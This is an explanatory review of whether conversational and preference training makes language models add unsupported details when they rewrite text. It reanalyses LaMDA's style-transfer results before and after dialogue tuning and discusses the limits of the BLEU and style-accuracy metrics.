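# Does training for engaging conversation make language models add unfaithful detail when they rewrite text?

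## Rewriting, unsupported additions and training for conversation

People use large language models to make their prose more formal, shorter or friendlier, and the rewritten version sometimes contains details that the original lacked. One proposed explanation is that training models to hold a good conversation teaches them to add interesting detail, and that they then do the same when rewriting. This suspicion first arose from a comparison of Google's LaMDA model before and after training on dialogue. Whether the explanation is right depends on what counts as an added detail and which part of the training is meant.

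### Rewriting and style transfer

*RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) treats rewriting as controlled text generation, in which the user supplies a text and a requirement, and the model modifies the text to meet it. Paraphrasing, shortening, elaborating and changing the tone all count as rewriting. So does style transfer, which *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) defines as changing a text from one style to another while preserving the content that does not depend on style. In one of its examples, "The kid is freaking out" becomes "That child is distressed."

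The qualification about content is needed because researchers in this field also count sentiment as a style. Another of Mukherjee and Dušek's examples turns "The food is tasteless" into "The food is delicious", which contradicts the source at the user's request. The subject, how the food tastes, stays the same. Someone checking such a rewrite has to accept the changed verdict and ask whether anything else changed. A version that also mentioned the view over the harbour would have added unsupported detail. Style and content are not always this easy to separate because, as Mukherjee and Dušek point out, a writer's subject influences their choice of words.

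### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Suppose that the source reads: "The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven, and the bread usually sells out by noon." The user asks for a more formal version. A model might return any of these:

- "The Mill Street bakery opens at seven o'clock, and its bread has generally sold out by midday." This is faithful.
- "The Mill Street bakery opens at nine o'clock, and its bread has generally sold out by midday." This contradicts the source.
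- "The Mill Street bakery, a family business, opens at seven o'clock, and its bread has generally sold out by midday." This contains an unsupported addition.

An unsupported addition is a claim in the rewrite that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. Read strictly, this definition also covers "nine o'clock". But the wrong hour replaces a detail in the source, while the family business is a new detail. The two errors may well have different causes, so they need separate counts.

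The word "implies" allows many details that the source doesn't state. For example, a rewrite warning that afternoon customers often find no bread would add nothing to the source. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a real case in which a summarization system correctly counted three fugitives in a news article that never gave the number.

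Most of the research literature calls unsupported output "hallucination" and divides it into two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. The division comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader could not infer from it. The intrinsic category covers slightly more than contradictions. It includes a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", where the article mentioned both Khan and the office but did not confirm that he had held it. Later definitions, such as the one in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), limit "intrinsic" to output that contradicts the source and use "extrinsic" for output that the source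 cannot verify. Under these later definitions, an extrinsic hallucination is nearly the same as an unsupported addition.

Nearly everyone can sort the bakery sentences, but real rewrites are harder. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that annotators agreed rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

### True additions and requested additions

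If the Mill Street bakery really is a family business, the third rewrite is factual because it matches the world, but still unfaithful because the source doesn't support it. Alansari and Luqman (2025) illustrate this difference in *Large Language Models Hallucination* with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds a completion date for the manuscript. The date may be correct, but nothing in the reference text supports it.

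Current models do the same when they rewrite. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. Two raters compared 80 of the rewrites, by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with their originals. One rewrite expanded "the hippocampus" into "the hippocampus, a brain region critical for learning and memory", adding textbook knowledge that the original had left out. Another described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned, which is much more serious in a report of an experiment.

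Researchers disagree on whether to tolerate unsupported additions that are true. Maynez and colleagues call these factual hallucinations and accept them when they improve a summary, arguing that a good summarizer draws on background knowledge. (Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their tests were wrong, but those systems date from 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to today's error rate.) The argument is weaker for style transfer, because a rewritten paragraph usually goes out under the name of the source's writer, who did not make the extra claim.

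Some instructions ask for new content. Shu and colleagues collected 102 examples in which people elaborated on a source text. These rewrites averaged about 2.07 times the length of the source, compared with 1.12 times when the task was to change the formality. The added material can still be false, but including it is not an error when the instruction asks for it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that the task and the expected scope of the output determine whether extra content counts as hallucination.

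Some instructions are harder to classify because they don't make clear whether the rewrite may add content. For example, a model generating training data for *RewriteLM* labelled a passage of marketing copy a boring sales pitch and proposed the instruction "make it more engaging". That could permit a new anecdote or only brisker sentences, and either reading is defensible. An evaluator has to choose one before looking at the outputs, because the choice can change whether an addition counts as permitted or unfaithful.

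### From base model to conversational model

Developers build a conversational model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. To get a rewrite from it, a user has to write a prompt that a rewrite would naturally continue, for instance by placing a few finished examples above the passage.

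The next stage is supervised tuning, in which the developer collects requests paired with good responses and the model learns to imitate the responses. In *RewriteLM*, each request was an instruction with a source text, and each response was a rewrite. When the examples are conversations, the process is called dialogue tuning.

Preference training then works from comparisons. Raters look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these choices train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number, r. Its training minimizes

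−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

A reward model is only an approximation to what raters like, and a language model that pursues its score too far can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the model for drifting from where it started. In the objective that Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, set out, training maximizes the average of

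r(x, y) − β log [ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the request, y is the response, p is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A rewrite that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.23 units of reward when β is 0.1 and 0.46 when β is 0.2. An embellishment has to raise the reward by more than this penalty for the change to be worthwhile.

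Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, trains the language model on the raters' choices with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. The trick, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives, is that the objective above has a known best solution:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

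where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log [ p / p₀ ] + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the request alone, so it cancels when one compares two responses to the same request. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

−log σ( β log [ p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) ] − β log [ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

which contains no reward model at all. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as much like ordinary supervised learning, and notes that it removes a weak point, since a poorly trained reward model can spoil everything downstream. Krasitskii and colleagues write that methods of this kind eliminate the KL penalty. That is true of the separate term, but the starting model is still there in the loss, and the *Survey* treats it as imposing the same constraint implicitly.

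Whether either method encourages embellishment depends on what raters reward. Both make additions such as calling the bakery a family business more common if raters prefer rewrites that contain them, and rarer if raters check each rewrite against its source and mark the additions down.

### The claim in testable form

In its testable form, the claim is that a model trained for engaging conversation makes more unsupported additions, on average, than the same model without that training, when the source, instruction and sampling rules are the same. Sampling rules determine how the program chooses among probable next words. Requested additions don't count. Comparing one company's chatbot with another company's base model wouldn't test the claim, because the two differ in many other ways.

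"That training" can refer to three things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Version of the claim | What the training does | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue tuning | Imitates chosen conversational responses | A base model, and the same model after dialogue tuning |
| Preference training | Moves the model toward outputs that raters, or a model of raters, prefer | A supervised model, and the same model after preference training |
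| Engagement training | Rewards outputs for being interesting or appealing to an audience | Two models tuned on the same conversations, only one of them with that reward |

Dialogue tuning might produce additions even with no rater involved, because the conversations it imitates are full of friendly asides, while preference training might reduce them. In *RewriteLM*, the reward marked a rewrite as bad when an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gave too low a score for support between source and rewrite. On such a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, support from the source averaged 0.63 for the outputs of the untuned PaLM 2 model, 0.93 after supervised tuning and 0.96 after reinforcement learning with that reward. This was training for rewriting, so it does not test the effect of training for conversation, but it does show that tuning does not always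 make models less faithful.

Preference training does not always make prose livelier. Krasitskii and colleagues found that it flattened the sentiment of summaries. The variance of sentiment scores was 0.210 after supervised tuning, between 0.184 and 0.073 after reinforcement learning, and between 0.168 and 0.141 after DPO. Oddly, the flattest summaries came from the heaviest KL penalty, which should have kept the model closest to its starting value of 0.210. Even so, the result suggests that we should not assume training on ordinary preference data rewards excitement, and that a claim about engagement training needs evidence that excitement was rewarded.

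### Longer and livelier rewrites

A longer or more colourful rewrite does not necessarily embellish the source. In the bakery example, "Set your alarm! The Mill Street bakery opens at seven, and by noon the bread is usually gone" is longer and much livelier than the source, but it makes no new claim about the bakery. "The family-run Mill Street bakery opens at seven" is half the length of the source, yet "family-run" is an unsupported addition. Scores for word overlap or style cannot reliably identify such additions either, since neither checks individual claims.

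Even where a reader has found real additions, their cause is still uncertain. Of the rewrites that Nakajima and Mizuno collected, 63.7% were longer than their originals, but the prompt had told the models to compress each abstract to its key points and then expand it into a "fully fleshed-out text". Some of the added background may be a response to that instruction. Average length also varied by model, from 0.90 times the original for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.36 times for Qwen3.8.

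In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise student essays about self-driving cars, sometimes with an instruction to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the argument, and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted them to change the substance. More importantly, the experiment cannot show whether conversational training caused the changes, because it did not include untuned versions of the models for comparison.

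A manual analysis in *CLEAR* (2025), covering only ten texts from each dataset, suggests a different cause. When asked to improve written arguments, Llama 3.1 invented further references if the original already contained some. It also copied stylistic peculiarities of the originals. The model may therefore have invented references by continuing a pattern in the text, which base models learn to do before they are trained for conversation.

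## The comparison that raised the question: LaMDA before and after dialogue tuning

The suspicion that conversational training leads models to embellish goes back to an experiment on LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) had LaMDA rewrite sentences from Yelp reviews, turning negative ones positive and positive ones negative. They used both the pretrained model and a version that Google had tuned on dialogue. The tuned version's rewrites shared less wording with human rewrites than the pretrained model's did.

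Reif and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in September 2021, wanted a prompt that would get a language model to rewrite text in any style without special training. They tried it on both versions of LaMDA but were not investigating dialogue tuning. What the comparison means for embellishment therefore depends on details that were incidental to their purpose, beginning with what the tuning consisted of.

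### How Google tuned LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that half of the untuned model's pretraining data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was Wikipedia, programming sites and other web text. So the experiment compares a model already trained on dialogue with one trained on more, better-chosen dialogue.

Thoppilan and colleagues wanted LaMDA's responses to be sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible response makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific response would not fit dozens of other conversations. If someone says they love Eurovision, "Me too" is not specific, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. They added interestingness because a response can be sensible and specific but still dull, like advice to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it. Raters were to call a response interesting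 if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty.

To collect examples, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long, for a total of 121,000 turns. (A table in the same paper gives 61,000, which is fewer than ten turns per conversation, perhaps because it counts only LaMDA's side.) Five other crowdworkers judged whether each response was sensible, specific and interesting, and each label needed three votes. Only sensible responses could count as specific, and only specific ones could count as interesting. The instructions also told raters to mark a response as not sensible if anything in it was factually wrong, so a witty but false response should have received none of the three labels, provided the raters noticed the error.

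LaMDA first learned to predict these labels so that it could grade responses. Thoppilan and colleagues then used it to grade 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000 that it rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and tuned the model to produce those turns in context. This dialogue tuning therefore trained LaMDA to imitate responses chosen partly for being interesting.

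The grades had another use once the model was answering users. It wrote several candidate responses, discarded any that it graded as unsafe, and returned the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability of a favourable label. Interestingness can contribute at most a fifth of the maximum score. Reif and colleagues describe how they sampled text from LaMDA and don't mention this ranking, so it may have played no part in their rewrites.

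LaMDA's training used separate data for safety and groundedness. For safety, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations, and raters checked the responses against a list of rules. A response is grounded if authoritative sources support its claims about the world. For groundedness, crowdworkers held another 4,000 conversations, looked up doubtful claims and corrected the model's replies. LaMDA learned to do the same using a search system.

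In one of Thoppilan and colleagues' examples, LaMDA's first draft about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne was enthusiastic about her work and claimed that she had helped to inspire Miró. But Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with a statement that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, which a museum's website supported. Critics of conversational training worry about this kind of lively invention, and this part of the tuning taught the model to remove it.

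Raters scored the 137-billion-parameter model at three points:

| Share of responses that raters judged | Before tuning | After quality and safety tuning | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| Grounded, out of those making claims about the world | 57.9% | 67.9% | 73.2% |
| Grounded, out of all responses | 41.3% | 50.5% | 62.3% |

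Specificity rose by 29 points, about three times as much as interestingness. If the tuning did teach LaMDA to add detail, training for specific responses is at least as plausible a cause as training for interesting ones.

The two groundedness rows have the same numerator, so dividing the lower by the upper gives the share of responses that made any claim about the world. That share rose from 71% to 85% with dialogue tuning, while the share of all responses that made unsupported claims fell from 30% to 23%. In conversation, both changes are improvements. In a rewrite, stating facts more readily could be a problem, since even true additions can be unfaithful. But nobody measured this on LaMDA's rewrites, and a model that learns to give facts to people who want information may not add them when it rewrites a sentence.

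Thoppilan and colleagues write that they sought interestingness "distinctly from its ability to engage the user in further interaction", so LaMDA was also not built to keep people talking.

Reif and colleagues mention none of these objectives. They describe the tuned model as the final LaMDA, fine-tuned on a curated, high-quality set of conversational data. That fits the 800,000 selected turns, but it leaves unclear whether their model also received the groundedness training. Their model may have differed from Thoppilan and colleagues' in other ways too. Reif and colleagues report pretraining data of 1.95 billion documents, while Thoppilan and colleagues report 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues.

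### The sentiment experiment

Reif and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the source text and the instruction, such as to make the text more positive. A five-shot prompt first gives five finished examples of the same kind of change. The "augmented zero-shot" prompt, which they introduced, instead gives examples of other kinds of rewriting, so it shows the format but not the requested style.

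Reif and colleagues scored the sentiment rewrites automatically in three ways. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the requested sentiment. Reference overlap is the BLEU score between the model's rewrite and a person's rewrite. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when two texts share more word sequences. It does not directly compare the model's rewrite with the source here. Perplexity measures how hard it is for another language model, in this case the small GPT-2, to predict the text. They treated lower perplexity as a sign of greater fluency.

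| Prompt | LaMDA version | Style accuracy (%) | Reference overlap (BLEU) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 69.7 | 28.6 | 397 |
| Zero-shot | After dialogue tuning | 59.1 | 17.6 | 138 |
| Five-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 83.2 | 19.8 | 240 |
| Five-shot | After dialogue tuning | 94.3 | 13.6 | 126 |
| Augmented zero-shot | Before dialogue tuning | 79.6 | 16.1 | 173 |
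| Augmented zero-shot | After dialogue tuning | 90.6 | 10.4 | 79 |

Reference overlap was 31% to 38% lower after tuning, depending on the prompt. With the five-shot and augmented prompts, style accuracy rose by about 11 points, so the tuned model followed the instruction more often while using less of the wording a person would have used. The zero-shot result is harder to interpret because accuracy fell too. Some of the tuned model's zero-shot outputs were conversational replies rather than rewrites, which would lower both scores even without any embellishment.

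The perplexities also fell with every prompt, meaning the tuned model's text was easier to predict. This fits a little poorly with the idea that the model had learned to be surprising. It doesn't rule out added detail, because a stock phrase about friendly staff is very predictable and may still be an unsupported addition.

Other factors affected overlap with the human rewrites at least as much as dialogue tuning did. The untuned model scored 12.5 points lower with the augmented prompt than with the zero-shot prompt, a larger drop than tuning caused with any prompt. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of similar size trained only to continue text, scored 43.8 with an augmented prompt, against 16.1 for untuned LaMDA, though the sampling settings differed. The older systems in the comparison, trained specifically for style transfer, scored from 5.1 to 55.2. The lowest-scoring was a 2018 system based on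 back-translation, which had no dialogue tuning. Its style accuracy of 90.5% almost equalled that of the tuned LaMDA with the augmented prompt, but its overlap score was about half of LaMDA's.

Reif and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on how they phrased the instruction. They tried four wordings of the augmented prompt on each version:

| Wording | Overlap before tuning | Overlap after tuning | Accuracy before tuning (%) | Accuracy after tuning (%) |
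|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more positive/negative" | 14.8 | 10.4 | 76.3 | 90.5 |
| "happier/sadder" | 15.5 | 9.6 | 62.6 | 85.9 |
| "more optimistic/pessimistic" | 14.1 | 10.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| "more cheerful/miserable" | 15.7 | 11.4 | 74.5 | 88.8 |

Across the prompt wordings, the untuned model's overlap ranged from 14.1 to 15.7 and the tuned model's from 9.6 to 11.4. Because these ranges do not meet, they are the paper's best evidence that the difference between the two versions was not caused by the choice of wording. There is some noise in the scores. For "more positive/negative", the untuned model scored 14.8 here and 16.1 in the main results, although the setup appears to be the same. That 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the versions, which was 3.9 to 5.9 points depending on the wording. However, the wording test cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect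 of prompt layout, because only the tuned model received its prompts as turns in a conversation.

### Why the overlap was low

In the main text, Reif and colleagues suggest that overlap with the human rewrites was low because their method "tends to add additional information to generated sentences". They give a different explanation in the appendix they cite for a deeper analysis. After looking through outputs, they write there that the rewrites often kept the meaning of the source but were worded differently from the human ones.

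Their example is the complaint "ever since joes has changed hands it's just gotten worse and worse". The human rewrite changes only "worse and worse" to "better and better". The model wrote that the establishment "has continued to provide excellent service, improving steadily since its change of ownership". The two rewrites share no two consecutive words, so the model's output scores very badly on BLEU.

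Most of the difference here is wording. "Its change of ownership" means the same as "changed hands", and "improving steadily" is a fair positive counterpart of "worse and worse". But the complaint never mentions service, and "continued" suggests that the service was already excellent under the previous owner, which doesn't follow from the complaint or from its positive counterpart. A strict reader would count at least one unsupported addition in a sentence that Reif and colleagues chose to illustrate rewording. Both explanations can apply to the same sentence.

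Reif and colleagues mention a further possible reason for LaMDA's lower overlap when they discuss the limits of their method. Systems trained on a style-transfer dataset are better at producing text that looks like that dataset. Many of the older systems had been trained on such data, but LaMDA had not, with or without dialogue tuning. That could lower LaMDA's overlap even if it added nothing to the text. Reif and colleagues also found that they could raise the overlap substantially by generating sixteen candidates and choosing the one closest to the source.

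None of these explanations is about dialogue tuning. The remark on added information refers to the augmented prompt, which both versions of LaMDA received, and explains why scores were lower than those of older systems. The four main conclusions Reif and colleagues draw from their results table concern the strengths and weaknesses of the augmented prompt, its success with GPT-3, the benefit of larger GPT-3 models and the advantage over plain zero-shot prompting. They do not discuss why the tuned LaMDA scored lower than the untuned one. Attributing that difference to added information is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper does not propose it.

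They also didn't count unsupported additions for either version. They report that models frequently hallucinated in style transfer, which they say can be an advantage in creative writing, but they don't distinguish the tuned model from the untuned one.

### Human ratings and output length

The paper also reports human ratings, mostly on a different task. Reif and colleagues took 50 sentences from stories on Reddit and asked for six changes to each: more descriptive, more comic, more melodramatic, with a metaphor, with the word "park" and with the word "balloon". They compared the augmented prompt with a zero-shot prompt, a request merely to paraphrase and their own rewrites. Six professional raters scored the results for style, preservation of meaning and fluency, giving 3,600 ratings in all. The augmented prompt's outputs scored almost as well as the human rewrites on all three measures.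 In a smaller test on sentiment and formality, raters also found the outputs comparable to human rewrites.

High ratings for meaning don't rule out serious embellishment, because the instructions tolerated extra information. In one published example, the original text describes an old man in a weatherbeaten brown coat standing in the middle of the street. In the more descriptive version, he is leaning against a telephone booth in the late afternoon sun, with snow on his coat. The sun and the snow are requested additions, but moving him out of the middle of the street contradicts the original, and nothing in the instruction called for it.

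The outputs were also long. Source sentences averaged 66 characters, the outputs of the augmented prompt 107 and human paraphrases 82. An appendix with somewhat higher averages has the figures for each change:

| Requested change | Source (characters) | Model's rewrite | Human rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| More descriptive | 75 | 190 | 124 |
| Include "balloon" | 75 | 135 | 98 |
| Include "park" | 75 | 124 | 94 |
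| More melodramatic | 75 | 124 | 116 |
| More comic | 75 | 116 | 97 |
| Include a metaphor | 75 | 110 | 110 |

The requests to add a single word give the clearest evidence. To work "park" into a sentence, people added 19 characters on average and the model added 49. For "balloon", the averages were 23 and 60. The instruction required little more than one new noun. Some of the model's extra text may be padding with no new claims, but the model probably often added new claims too.

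When Reif and colleagues used the same prompt to request only a paraphrase, the model's outputs averaged 87 characters, 12 more than the source, and raters judged them faithful. So the model did not add material to everything it rewrote. But raters scored these paraphrases as highly formal and melodramatic, though neither quality was requested. The researchers concluded that the method's outputs generally drift toward those styles, and suggested that future work examine which styles large language models tend to produce.

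A drift toward melodrama is roughly what one would expect if training for interesting conversation had affected the model's prose, but raters saw only the dialogue-tuned version's attempts at these sentences. The drift, the long outputs and the wandering old man could all have been there before Google tuned the model on dialogue.

Reif and colleagues also built a story editor around the method and collected 333 requests from 30 members of a creative writing group. One writer asked for a line of dialogue about icicles to be more interesting. The model returned the line unchanged but added a sentence in which the other characters realize what the speaker meant, and the writer accepted the suggestion. The addition works well in fiction, but adding an event like this to a news report would be fabrication. We can infer little from this example about whether dialogue tuning was responsible.

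### Dialogue tuning as an explanation

The experiment has much of the design needed to test dialogue tuning, since it compares a model with a tuned version of itself on the same kind of sentences. It gives fairly good evidence that the tuned version, prompted in its own conversational format, departed further from the wording of human rewrites. It does not show whether the tuned version also departed further from the content of the sources. Someone could have settled that by reading the outputs of both versions and counting the additions.

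Even a clear rise in that count would not have shown that selecting for interestingness caused it. Google selected the tuning data for safety, sensibleness, specificity and interestingness together, and Thoppilan and colleagues report no version tuned on dialogue chosen without regard to interestingness. A rise could have come from selecting for specific replies, from the conversational format or from the tuned model's greater tendency to state facts.

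LaMDA's tuning also differed from the preference training described earlier. Raters labelled responses one at a time, and the developers used the labels to select text for the model to imitate. They did not use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people liked. The result therefore does not show what RLHF or DPO does to a rewrite. The model also had no training in changing a text's style on request, and its developers described it as a recipe for making "LaMDAs" rather than a finished product.

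## Reading overlap and style accuracy together

After dialogue tuning, LaMDA's rewrites overlapped less with the references and, with two of the three prompts, scored higher on style accuracy. The tuned model may have embellished its sources, or it may have followed the instruction more boldly in its own words. How well the two scores can distinguish these possibilities depends on how researchers calculate the scores.

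### How BLEU scores a rewrite

To score a rewrite, BLEU checks its sequences of one, two, three and four words against those of a comparison text. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the number of matching sequences divided by the number of sequences in the rewrite. The score is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a length penalty. If the rewrite has c words and the comparison text has r, then B is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

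Without the penalty, a rewrite could score 100 by repeating only the opening of the comparison text. A rewrite consisting of the first six words of a twelve-word text matches perfectly, but B is exp(−1), or about 0.37, so it scores 37. Long rewrites have no such penalty, although each extra unmatched word lowers the precisions.

The complaint about a change of owners in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* makes a good worked example. The human rewrite of "ever since joes has changed hands it's just gotten worse and worse" only swaps "worse" for "better", while the model's rewrite is a new fifteen-word sentence. Compared with the source, they score as follows:

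| Sequence length | Human rewrite: matches | Model's rewrite: matches |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 of 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Two words | 8 of 11 | 0 of 14 |
| Three words | 7 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Four words | 6 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| BLEU | about 73 | 0 |

Neither rewrite is shorter than the source, so B is 1 for both. The human rewrite scores 0.73, the fourth root of 0.283, which is the product of its four precisions. The model's rewrite shares only "has" and "since" with the source, so at least one of its precisions is zero, and because BLEU multiplies them, its score is zero too. Some programs smooth the score to avoid this. Adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction for the longer sequences would give the model's rewrite about 0.08. Researchers also usually pool the counts from all their test sentences before calculating BLEU, so one rewrite without matches doesn't reduce a whole system's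 score to zero.

### Source overlap and reference overlap

The scores in the table are source overlap, while the LaMDA scores from Reif and colleagues are reference overlap. Papers often call both "BLEU". For example, *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024) reports BLEU against the source, while *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) reports it against a reference.

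An unchanged copy of the complaint has a source overlap of 100. Its reference overlap is 73, because it differs from the human version in the same two words. Both kinds of overlap therefore reward a model for leaving the text alone. Reference overlap also depends on which words the person chose. If the source is "the bread was stale" and the person wrote "the bread was fresh", a model that writes "the bread was superb" stays just as close to the source but matches one fewer word in the reference.

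Source overlap is the better measure of how far a model has moved from its source, but it doesn't detect invented detail. If a model adds the unsupported phrase "thanks to the new chef" to the human rewrite of the complaint, the sentence still has a source overlap of 49. "Joes has steadily improved under its new owners" invents nothing but scores 0 without smoothing, because it shares no three-word sequence with the source.

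In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) object to BLEU on similar grounds. They write that it correlates unreliably with human judgements of meaning, discourages varied wording and gives important words no extra weight. In the sentence about the Mill Street bakery, changing "seven" to "nine" lowers the score as much as changing "usually" to "generally".

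### How researchers measure style accuracy

Researchers usually train the classifier behind a style-accuracy score on sentences that people wrote in each style. Reif and colleagues instead used a ready-made sentiment classifier from the company Hugging Face. They also gave a score of zero when LaMDA returned no rewrite inside the curly brackets their prompt required, so some of the zeros may reflect formatting errors rather than a failure to change the style.

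Classifiers make mistakes even on ordinary text. Krishna and colleagues found that 14 of 23 earlier style-transfer papers used a classifier with one convolutional layer. When they tested that design on Shakespearean and modern English, it was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a classifier built on the larger RoBERTa model. Mukherjee and colleagues trained an English sentiment classifier that was right 93.4% of the time, but their classifier for toxic Hindi was right only 70.9% of the time.

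Even perfect rewrites would score about 93% in English sentiment transfer if the classifier erred as often on them as on its test sentences. GPT-3.5 scored 95.1% on that task when its prompt included examples, so its rewrites were probably a little easier to classify than human-written sentences. At this level, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence of which model changed the style better.

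A model can also satisfy the classifier while ignoring its source. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, followed an older sentiment-transfer system through its training. One of its sources was a complaint about "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word". Halfway through its first pass over the training data, the system turned this into "the food is the best and the food is the". Its style accuracy at that point was 87%. After seven and a half passes the rewrite at least mentioned the host and the table again, and accuracy had fallen to 58%. (Their measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 0.65 to 0.81 between the two rewrites, so 0.65 on that scale can mean that almost nothing of the source is left.)

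Invented detail can help a model in the same way. A friendlier version of the bakery sentence that praises the "wonderful staff" gives a sentiment classifier two more words to use. The praise would raise style accuracy and lower overlap, as happened to LaMDA's scores with the five-shot and augmented prompts. But a faithful rewrite in new, more emphatic words would also raise accuracy and lower overlap.

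### Copies and other ways to score well

A model that returned every source unchanged would have a source overlap of 100 and almost no style accuracy. Liu and Koehn include such a copy in their tests of systems that imitate a target style. They compare it with several ways of prompting or tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and report reference overlap:

| Requested style | Copy: accuracy (%) | Copy: overlap | Most accurate system: accuracy (%) | Most accurate system: overlap |
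|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert medical prose | 10.7 | 14.01 | 79.7 | 13.59 |
| Shakespearean English | 0.9 | 15.35 | 84.2 | 17.35 |
| Formal English | 14.9 | 16.54 | 64.4 | 24.32 |
| Non-toxic English | 1.2 | 20.03 | 93.5 | 17.91 |

On the medical texts, the unchanged copy had more reference overlap than any system in the main comparison, so ranking by overlap alone would have put it first. The copy's accuracy shows how often the classifier detects the requested style in text that nobody has rewritten. For formal English, that is about one sentence in seven, so a system with 15% accuracy does about as well as copying the input.

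Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem. Krishna and colleagues built a deliberately useless system that copied its input some of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the requested style. The copies scored well on similarity, and the random sentences scored well on style. On formality transfer, the geometric mean of the system's average style accuracy, similarity and fluency was 58.9, slightly above two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5.

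Krishna and colleagues' remedy is to combine the scores for each sentence before averaging:

J = average over all sentences x of A(x) × S(x) × F(x)

Here A is 1 if the classifier detects the requested style and 0 if it doesn't, S is similarity in meaning, and F is 1 if the sentence is fluent and 0 if it isn't. Copies nearly always have an A of 0, and random sentences have a low S. On this measure, the useless system scored 7.3, the real ones scored 20.0 and 18.6, and human rewrites scored 83.8.

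Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, exploited the scores more aggressively, starting from the outputs of real systems. They took a batch of rewritten Yelp reviews and replaced each one that the classifier put in the wrong style. The replacement was a copy of whichever correctly styled rewrite in the batch shared the most wording with the source. A complaint about a sandwich might thus end up with a cheerful sentence about pizza as its rewrite. Accuracy rose to 100%. Source overlap stayed within the range seen when they retrained the same system, and reference overlap increased. The researchers still recommend reporting reference overlap alongside the other two scores because they consider it the most informative of the three.

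Nothing suggests that LaMDA did anything of this kind, but even good scores on both measures do not guarantee a faithful rewrite.

### The trade-off between the scores

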